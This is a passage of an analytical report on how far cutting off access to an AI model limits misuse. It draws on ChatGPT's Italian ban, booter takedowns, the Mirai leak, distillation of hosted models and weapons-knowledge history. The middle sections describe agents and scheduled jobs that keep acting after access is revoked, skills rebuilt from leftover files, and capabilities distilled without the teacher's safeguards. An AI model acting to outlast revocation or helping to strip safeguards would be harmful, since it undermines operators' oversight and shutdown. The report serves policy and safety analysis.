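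$$\text{Effect} = (\text{Italy}_{\text{after}} - \text{Italy}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{neighbours}_{\text{after}} - \text{neighbours}_{\text{before}})$$

Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It measures the effect of the ban only if Italian output would otherwise have followed the same trend as output in neighbouring countries.

In the first two working days after the ban, the daily chance of publishing a finished piece of software fell by 1 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in Austria and France, among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. This 1.2-point difference is about half the usual rate of 2.4%. From the third working day there was no clear difference.

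The paper's headline result, that output fell by half, refers to a rare event. Programmers' total activity on GitHub did not measurably fall, and people who listed no organisation showed no effect.

The economists later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly. This time they found no significant change in output overall. Programmers with newer accounts did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down less experienced programmers.

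The clearest loss was in routine work. The chance that a programmer would close an "issue" (a reported bug or outstanding task) fell by about a third from a low starting point. To check this result, the economists reran the analysis with an imaginary ban a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter 2022, and neither test showed the same pattern.

A separate study of the same ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), reports an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian programmers' productivity. These results are hard to reconcile in detail, but losing ChatGPT seems to have disrupted some work for a few days and made little difference to most programmers' output.

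One reason is that they had substitutes. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, was still available in Italy, and so were the chatbots Claude and Bard. Another is that the block was easy to get round. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's internet traffic through another country, so an Italian could appear to be in Austria, where ChatGPT was still running.

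On the first working day of the ban, Italian Google searches about VPNs were an estimated 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than they would have been without it. The increase faded over the next three days, probably because people had found what they needed. Searches show only interest, but the use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where its users are, also rose by about 9%.

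Italy's ban suggests that a shutdown in only one country may not stop misuse, because ordinary programmers with no criminal experience seem to have regained access to ChatGPT within days. Since some people in the "banned" group were still using it, Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower limit on the effect of losing ChatGPT. A VPN would not have helped Fable's users, because Anthropic had switched the model off in every country.

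A similar ban today would probably reduce output more than the 2023 ban did. In 2023, ChatGPT could help with a piece of code, and a programmer could get by without it for a few days. Somebody who now hands whole projects to an agent has more to lose, and the experiments on skill suggest that such a person would keep little of the agent's ability after losing access to it.

### Attacks for hire

Few of the people in these two cases were criminals. The best evidence about criminals comes from the trade in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month. Their customers need almost no skill, and many seem to be teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Booters don't involve AI, but their customers are in much the same position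 as someone who rents an AI agent to do harm, because both pay for the result and need not learn how to produce it.

Police have repeatedly seized booters in batches. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by counting attacks each week through decoy machines that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic. They modelled the long-term trend and seasonal pattern, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied later seizures using four sets of attack data and records of visits to the seized sites.

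| Event | What closed | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The booter market on HackForums, a large hacking forum | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Webstresser, then the biggest booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | Seven working booters | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | The 48 largest booters, half of those then working | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
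| May 2023 | 11 booters, nine of them for the second time | No clear fall | – |

These falls are worthwhile but small when spread over a year. A 32% fall for ten weeks amounts to about three weeks' worth of attacks, or 6% of the annual total. A 30% fall for six weeks amounts to less than two weeks' worth.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic records from a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction after the December 2018 seizures. One booter soon returned at a new address. In Collier and colleagues' data, attacks began increasing again in March, when another seized service returned under a similar name.

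By 2022 operators recovered faster from seizures. Of the 48 booters seized that December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned, typically in less than two days. Some operators kept spare web addresses ready and gave customers extra subscription days to make up for the interruption.

The booters that returned after December 2022 got 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered within weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that users switched to other methods. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, so evidently many people knew of alternatives. In the harm model, switching to another booter is re-entry through an equivalent service, and the chance of re-entry can stay high even if the original service never returns.

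Casual customers seem easier to discourage. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the people who had paid a booter called vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. This small inconvenience apparently put off most of the rest, at least from that service. Vu and colleagues think the people still using booters after December 2022 were a smaller and more committed group, which would help explain why the May 2023 seizures achieved so little.

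It is also hard to tell how much of each fall the loss of the services caused. The police tend to act just before Christmas, when attacks usually rise with the school holidays but sometimes dip instead. In one of Vu and colleagues' datasets, attacks fell by about 39% after the December 2022 seizures, but they had fallen by about 37% the Christmas before, when there was no takedown. Another dataset had no such dip in 2021, so the seizures probably had an effect, but the researchers treat their figures as an upper limit on it.

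Fear may account for some of the rest. The police arrested three booter operators in December 2018 and at least six people in December 2022, so customers lost their supplier and were frightened in the same week. Attacks have also fallen after court cases alone. They dropped by 24% for three weeks when a British teenager was sentenced over vDOS, more than a year after its main operators were arrested. That fall was slightly bigger than the one after Webstresser was seized. But Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from court cases, and other events may explain some of these drops.

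The most striking result came from advertisements rather than a seizure. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Its effect seems to have worn off after the advertisements stopped, but it lasted at least six months, about twice as long as the longest fall in the table. The agency used advertisements again in 2022, and also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, so nobody can say how much the seizures achieved on their own.

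### The Mirai leak

Mirai is software for committing the same crime, but its users hold their own copies. It takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, forming a network called a botnet. Its operator can then order thousands of these devices to flood a target at once. In September 2016, a Mirai botnet hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with the largest such attack reported until then.

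On 30 September, the software's source code appeared on HackForums. According to Collier and colleagues, its author seems to have feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy, since possession would prove little if thousands of people had the code. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet launched an even larger attack on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and many users could not reach Twitter, PayPal, Reddit or Netflix.

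In September 2018 a US court sentenced three men to five years' probation and $127,000 in compensation for writing and using Mirai. The sentences were light because the men had helped investigators identify other suspects and companies deal with attacks. One of them later received six months of home confinement and had to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University. Although the men cooperated fully, neither they nor anyone else could withdraw the code, because they no longer controlled the copies.

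People have kept adapting Mirai's leaked code. Moobot, a botnet program descended from Mirai, was still infecting routers when the authorities took down a network of them in 2024, more than seven years after the leak. Attackers were still scanning for routers that used the manufacturer's default password, the weakness Mirai had exploited in 2016. Vu and colleagues cite an analysis that found no significant fall in this scanning after the takedown.

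Malicious software can also outlast its operator's control. Vu and colleagues point out that millions of computers were still infected with Conficker, the software behind another large botnet, years after defenders had cut it off from its controllers. An infected machine does much less harm when it receives no orders. The persistence of Mirai's code is worse because anyone with a copy can set up new controllers.

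### How far the comparison goes

Closing a booter service reduced attacks for three to 13 weeks, when it worked at all, while the published Mirai code was still in use after seven years. This comparison gives less support than it seems to for the claim that revocable help is safer, because the first figure measures how long a shutdown kept attacks down and the second measures only how long people found a use for the code. The leak may have added many attacks or relatively few. Other people could have written similar software, and some probably would have after seeing the attack on Krebs.

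Published attack code also needs vulnerable targets. Mirai has lasted partly because people keep buying devices and leaving the default password unchanged. An attack on a single flaw such as Log4Shell usually loses its value sooner, so Mirai may be close to the worst case for how long leaked code stays dangerous.

The comparison between Mirai and booters is more relevant to open-weight models than to teaching. Someone who downloaded Mirai did not need to understand it, and the file did not fade with disuse as a skill does. Both Mirai and booters help the user act, but the user keeps a copy of Mirai, while someone else hosts a booter. Comparing them is therefore close to comparing the same agent in downloaded and hosted form, which would isolate the effect of revocability. It cannot show how long dangerous knowledge lasts in a person's head.

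Even that comparison is imperfect, because booters run on software that their operators hold, and that software can help restore a service that has been shut down. The source code of many booters has leaked, and at least one operator who left the business after the 2022 seizures tried to sell the code. When the police seized a booter's web address, the operator usually still had the program and could put it on another site, which would explain why some booters were back within a day.

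The booters' quick recovery may therefore exaggerate how fast a withdrawn AI service would return. A booter's operator wants to keep serving criminals and has everything needed to start again. Anthropic operated Fable 5, and once it switched the model off, no customer had a copy to run elsewhere. A shutdown would offer much less protection if someone stole the model's trained parameters or if an open-weight model became equally good at attacks. Then anyone with enough computing power could open a replacement service, and the booters' record suggests that a shutdown would delay attackers by a few weeks.

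## What users keep after access ends

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers lost the model but kept whatever it had made for them. Such residue may be files, a job still running on somebody else's computer or, in the worst case, a second model that learned from the first. In the harm model, a residue above 3.33 makes the service more dangerous than teaching.

### Saved work

Anthropic investigated an espionage group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, whose members included two undergraduates. The group had Claude search for unknown flaws in network equipment and security products around the clock, and kept each attack that worked in a private collection. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations and took student records from an education company.

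Anthropic banned the group's accounts. A ban ends the search for new flaws, but it doesn't empty the collection.

The group had also saved its target lists, stolen passwords, standing instructions and notes on how far each break-in had got, so that Claude could resume a campaign partway through. A different model could probably read the same notes, so a banned group that moved to another service would lose Claude's abilities but keep most of its progress.

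Propagandists had built up similar material. Anthropic found operations that reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, along with lists of forbidden words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. The files were complete enough that the people producing the content didn't need to know one another. One operator was writing a course to teach the method, which would pass on to others what the operator had learned from using the service.

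The experiments on skill make files like these look more important. People who let an AI do their work remembered little of it afterwards, but someone with a good set of instructions doesn't have to remember much.

### How saved work loses value

Some of this material goes out of date within days, and some of it lasts for decades.

| What the user saved | What makes it useless | How long it probably lasts |
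|---|---|---|
| An attack on a flaw that has a fix | Victims install the fix | Days for careful victims, years for careless ones |
| An attack on an unreported flaw | Someone else finds and fixes the flaw | Unpredictable |
| Malicious software | Security products learn to recognise it | Often short, unless someone keeps rebuilding it |
| Stolen passwords | The owners change them | Short, once they notice the theft |
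| Stolen identity records | Almost nothing | Decades |
| Instruction files | Models or targets change | Long, and a better model may make them more useful |

A security fix protects only the people who have installed it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. AI has made the wait before installation more dangerous because it can turn fixes into attacks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working attacks from them by itself. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Open-weight models can do some of this too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users.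 It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A banned user whose old attacks stop working can therefore make new ones with an open-weight model.

Unreported flaws also lose value as other people find them, but an attacker may need only one. Suppose a group knows of twelve when its access ends, and software makers fix each one with a probability of 10% a month. After a year, an average of 3.4 remain unfixed, and there is a 98% chance that at least one does. After two years, the average is about one and the chance is 63%. The 10% is invented, and the real rate may be rising now that defenders use AI models to search for the same flaws.

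The harm model can take account of this ageing. If saved work lets a banned user continue at a share $s$ of their former rate of harm $h_S$, and the work loses value at a rate $a$ a year, the residue is

$$R = \frac{s\,h_S}{a}$$

With $h_S = 20$ as before, material that lasts an average of one year exceeds the threshold of 3.33 if $s$ is above a sixth, while material that lasts three months exceeds it only if $s$ is above two thirds. Frequent updates and password changes therefore make bans more effective, though the AI company controls neither.

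### Agents that are still running

An agent that calls a hosted model at every step stops soon after the account closes, because its next request fails. But it may already have set up work that doesn't need the model. In a campaign that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. Once written, a simple script can do that without AI. The hacktivist who used stolen keys had also tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

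Even the legitimate owner of an agent can find it hard to stop everything the agent has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that leaves a message in another company's queue and reserves something there. The owner cancels the task, gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token and sees the program exit. The other company's system then reads the message and completes the action, because it accepted the work before the owner cancelled.

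The proposed remedy first retires the owner's permission in a central record, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Every provider that could still carry out an action then adds a "fence", a last-moment check that rejects anything relying on the retired permission. Work that someone else has independently authorised can continue.

Zhu and Wang tested this in a simulation with 17 expected outcomes, all of which occurred. In three runs, an action scheduled before the shutdown still went through. Two of these runs had only a cancellation, and the third retired the permission but had no fence. Four other runs rejected the same kind of action. Two of them had both parts of the remedy, one rejected the action after a restart, and one rejected it from an out-of-date process. No real providers took part, so the test shows how revocation can fail but not how often. If a provider can't supply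 evidence that it has stopped, their method returns "indeterminate" rather than treating silence as success.

This limits what a ban can do, because the fence has to be where the action happens, which in a cyberattack may be at the victim's email provider or a rival AI company. The company that closes the account has no authority over either and can only warn them. A banned attacker also wants the agent to continue, unlike the owner Zhu and Wang describe, who wants it to stop.

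*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem. An agent's owner removes a "skill", such as a saved procedure or a helper program, from the list of things the agent can use, but the agent may still have old files, transcripts and memory entries that describe it. In a simulated workspace with no defence, the skill could be rebuilt from these leftovers in all 88 attack cases. Clearing out the leftovers and blocking suspicious steps reduced the number to 10. Because the researchers designed the cases to make rebuilding possible, the 100% is not a real-world rate. But a banned misuser has every reason to keep the leftovers and skip the defence.

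Agents on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls) are the extreme case. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that outlive their owners on such a network and have no off switch. Most of the paper is deliberate fiction, but it starts from a real project, Spore.fun, which since 2024 has run agents that hold their own digital wallets, raise money to pay for their computing and create successors. Such an agent still needs a model. If it rents one from an AI company, the company can refuse to serve it, but if it uses an open-weight model on a decentralised network, there may be nobody to ask to cut it off.

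### How to copy a model's abilities

A user can also leave with part of the model's own ability. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The developer prepares a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if possible. After throwing out the bad answers, the developer adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make the teacher's answers more likely, which means reducing

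$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student would give the same answer. The developer may also have the teacher grade the student's later attempts. None of this requires the teacher's parameters, so a company can keep them perfectly secure and still lose much of what makes them valuable.

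Distillation is common and often legitimate, since AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using it covertly, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. The June and September figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added.

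| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals measure activity and don't show how much ability the developers copied. Anthropic thinks there were more than enough exchanges, because in its own research distillation produced large gains from fewer. Copying can also be fast. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during a campaign by the developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half the campaign's traffic to that model within 24 hours.

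More worryingly, Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges it was trained on contain little about either. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which the model learns from the exchanges and can apply to any subject. If that is right, blocking every dangerous question will not keep dangerous ability out of a copy, because the copy can gain it from harmless answers. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, so its size is hard to judge.

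The student model gains the ability without the teacher model's safeguards. Filters and account checks are part of the hosted service, and whoever trains the student decides whether it learns to refuse any requests.

Safeguards hindered one attempt to copy hacking ability directly. Zhipu's researchers first tried Fable, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A developer who wants to copy an ability needs only one capable model that will demonstrate it.

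### What the accused companies and China say

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold China back. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

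China's Ministry of Commerce has replied to similar American accusations about Moonshot's model Kimi K3. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry says the claims lack evidence and amount to a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases.

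Anthropic is accusing its competitors largely on the basis of its own records, although it says industry partners saw some of the same actors on their platforms. Government testers have measured what several Chinese models can do, but their tests can't establish where the models learned to do it.

The dispute over distillation matters less for revocability than it seems to. If Moonshot or Alibaba developed an ability independently and published the model, Anthropic still couldn't stop the people who downloaded it by closing their accounts. Distillation mainly affects how soon such a model becomes available.

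### Open weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once people can download a model's parameters, their requests no longer pass through the developer's computers, and the developer permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People can share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but a user who has the parameters can often undo this training easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model refused a few hacking tasks but complied after being asked again a few times.

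The developer can still decide when to publish. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model for hacking. Z.ai could have reversed its decision before the release.

Open-weight models are so widely distributed that a recall is hard to imagine. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and that other developers have made over 300,000 variants. One person or machine may download a model many times, so the number of users is far smaller, but a single surviving copy is enough to start distributing a model again.

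### How long the head start lasts

A company's power over a capability therefore lasts only until an open-weight model matches it. Several groups have estimated how long that takes, usually by measuring how long after a closed model an open one first reached the same score. Most recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of 3 December, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, 177 days behind.

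The gap seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines several tests, while AISI ran its own tests on short tasks and long simulated attacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

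| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
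| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for the tests. AISI had earlier measured the gap in hacking at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by summer 2026.

The time an open model takes to catch up limits what any ban can achieve. Suppose a misuser starts on the day a hosted model comes out and loses access after three weeks. If an open model catches up after 93 days, the ban keeps the capability from them for 72 days. If they start two months later, the ban keeps it from them for only 12 days. If the open model takes six and a half months to catch up, these periods are about 177 and 117 days.

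The ten-period example can be adjusted in the same way. Suppose each period is a month, and that once an open model catches up, neither the hosted service nor the teaching adds further harm, because anyone could get the same help from the open model. If the open model arrives after six months, the service becomes worse to permit than the knowledge at a harm of 85 a month, down from 141. If it arrives after three months, the threshold is 43.

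The open model also weakens the case against teaching, since less of the later harm is then due to the provider that taught the knowledge. The difference between the two kinds of help disappears, but the danger probably grows because more people can get both.

A leading provider always has something left to withhold, because its own models keep improving. At any moment it controls roughly the last three to seven months of progress, which may include the most dangerous abilities. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix systems before attackers get similar tools. The delay can have lasting value, because flaws fixed during it stay fixed when the open model arrives.

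### Copies and old tools without the service

The preceding argument may well overstate what people keep, because a copy is usually worse than the original. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. It found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An attacker who needs a model to complete a long attack unaided therefore loses more from a ban than the short tests suggest.

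Attackers don't save money by staying on the hosted service. One long run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Saved tools also need maintenance. The operators of the Russian espionage campaign had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malware, and rebuild it whenever one did. If they lost access and had no substitute, the next tool detected would be out of use until a person repaired it. Anthropic thinks this automatic rebuilding could let attackers get past new defences faster than defenders can produce them, so taking it away would restore an important advantage to defenders.

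But that advantage depends on the attacker having no other model, and rebuilding may not require the best one. A banned group could keep its collection of attacks, notes and instruction files and connect them to an open-weight model that is six months behind. This model would be weaker than the one they lost, but it may be good enough for routine repairs, and nobody could ban them from using it.

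## Case histories: weapons knowledge held by people

A person's skill fades, unlike a saved file, but the harm model's 20% annual rate of fading was a guess. The history of weapons programmes offers better evidence, because states have spent eighty years trying to acquire dangerous knowledge, keep it and deny it to others.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that, contrary to a common view, nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Textbook physics will survive, but weapons designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. If they stop designing and train no successors, that knowledge will be lost when they die. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent them to some extent.

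MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the nuclear material to be hard to produce and the bomb easy to design. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

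Copying the bomb was hard too. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

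These delays had other causes besides missing skill. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article for a CIA journal, describes a clearer case. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. Missing skill may not fully explain these failures either, because the designers had deliberately tried new materials and techniques.

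Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 designers at that level.

### What written instructions leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in a harmless field. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes several laboratories that wanted to build a new type of laser. The journals contained very good information about it, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that everyone who relied on written articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work.

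One cause was a wire that was too long. Scientists who had only a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, too far from the part it powered, while those who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a frame that held it close. In a later case, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) found that Western scientists had taken about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how well sapphire vibrates, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

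The wire is easy to explain once somebody realises that it matters, but even a good cyclist can't put most of the skill of riding into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers both as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A chatbot could pass on the advice about the wire if anyone had written it down, but not the cyclist's balance.

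Manufacturers can also build skill into equipment, so that the skill is not lost when its first practitioners retire. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories once depended on a single technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now they buy a machine.

### How far uninvention goes

The best counterexample also comes from Livermore. In the 1960s the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, to find out whether a small country could do the same. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But they produced only a paper design and did not have to build or detonate a bomb, the stages where the British and the first Livermore designers had run into trouble.

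MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly. This is a large concession about misuse, because a terrorist may be satisfied with an inefficient and unreliable device, while a state that wants a dependable arsenal needs the judgement of experienced designers. Later builders also know from the start that a bomb is possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not.

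Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* contrasts Jonathan Schell's view that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world with a warning from another writer, Ford, that a state may find it terribly hard to relearn how to build the weapons after a long time without them. Both can be right, because Schell is concerned with whether the weapons could return and Ford with how difficult that would be. Dennis takes a similar middle position, arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined state but causes more early failures, raises the cost and gives other countries time to respond.

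### Trained people who failed

Biological weapons require no rare metals or enormous factories, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies such weapons programmes at George Mason University, believes that knowledge is the greater barrier to making them. In George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, she points out that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily turn into the ability to make a weapon. Much of the difficulty lies in how scientists share what they know and learn from one another.

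The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history. When it moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, it sent experienced staff along with the written procedures, but the plant still needed years to get the process working. Iraq's programme had less continuity, because it closed its first biological weapons institute in the late 1970s after poor results and started again in the 1980s with a new team.

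Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but harmed nobody. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that intangible factors, such as how a programme organises and manages its people, held back Aum and South Africa's small programme as they had much larger ones. Secrecy made matters worse because a group in hiding has to limit who may talk to whom, so its members can't easily learn from each other's mistakes.

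These cases do not prove that a small group must fail, because a few better decisions might have changed the outcome. Aum never became good at making weapons in general, but it made a nerve agent well enough to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### Knowledge that travelled

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about uranium enrichment in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands on a project for the European company URENCO. Nobody could take back what he had learned. He brought it home, and Pakistan used it in its weapons programme. His network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran based its first centrifuges on his designs, so his knowledge contributed to a programme that the United States was still bombing about fifty years after he left the Netherlands.

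But the recipients did not benefit equally. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, though Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill the work required. Even in Pakistan, which had trained people and an industry, the bomb design and enriched uranium that China reportedly provided in 1982 seem to have sped up the work only a little, and scientists still had to learn how to build the weapon.

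After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists suddenly faced poverty, and American officials feared that they would sell their skills. Dennis finds that Iran apparently hired one to teach its engineers about a weapons component. But Physics Today asks where newer nuclear programmes found their staff if not among unemployed Soviet weapons designers, which suggests that such hiring does not explain how the programmes grew.

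### What states do about people who know

Since a state can't make a scientist forget, it has to influence what the scientist does, or who else can learn from them.

| Measure | Example | What happens to the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and redirect | The United States and its partners funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists | It survives, but its holders have less reason to sell it |
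| Watch | US intelligence followed South Africa's covert nuclear programme in reasonable detail | It survives, but other states get a warning |
| Restrict money, travel and materials | The United Nations put the Iranian scientist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani on its sanctions list in 2007 | It survives, but is harder to use |
| Prosecute | Britain imprisoned Fuchs in 1950 | He could pass on no more, but the Soviet Union had tested its bomb in 1949 |
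| Kill | Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2026 | Whatever the victims had not passed on is lost |

Paying weapons scientists is the gentlest of these measures and perhaps the most sensible. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) describes how the Nunn–Lugar programme and related efforts treated steady employment as part of arms control. The International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1992, gave weapons scientists peaceful research to do. Nobody can count the sales of expertise that these programmes prevented, but they seem not to have stopped the scientist who apparently taught Iran's engineers.

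Sanctions had little visible effect on Abbasi-Davani's career. He ran Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2011 to 2013 and later sat in parliament. Sanctions can stop someone from buying equipment abroad, but they do much less when that person's own government wants the work done.

In the harm model, payments and sanctions lower the rate of harm $h_K$ without affecting what anyone knows. Killing experts removes some of the knowledge. Frightening away students and successors lowers the rate $t$ at which people pass it on. This may matter most over the long run, because a programme whose members pass on knowledge faster than it is lost can recover from almost any single loss.

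### The killing of Iran's nuclear scientists

Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists during its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that nine of the ten most senior were killed in their homes at the same time so that none could be warned. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 dead, including one scientist's wife and an AI expert whom Israel may not have targeted.

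Officials immediately disagreed about what the killings had achieved. Agahi reports that Israel's ambassador to France expected significant damage to Iran's ability to rebuild. An Iranian official replied that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of the university that lost five of them admitted that replacing their contribution would take time. *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025), from the British defence institute RUSI, says that killing scientists would not be enough to destroy the country's latent knowledge.

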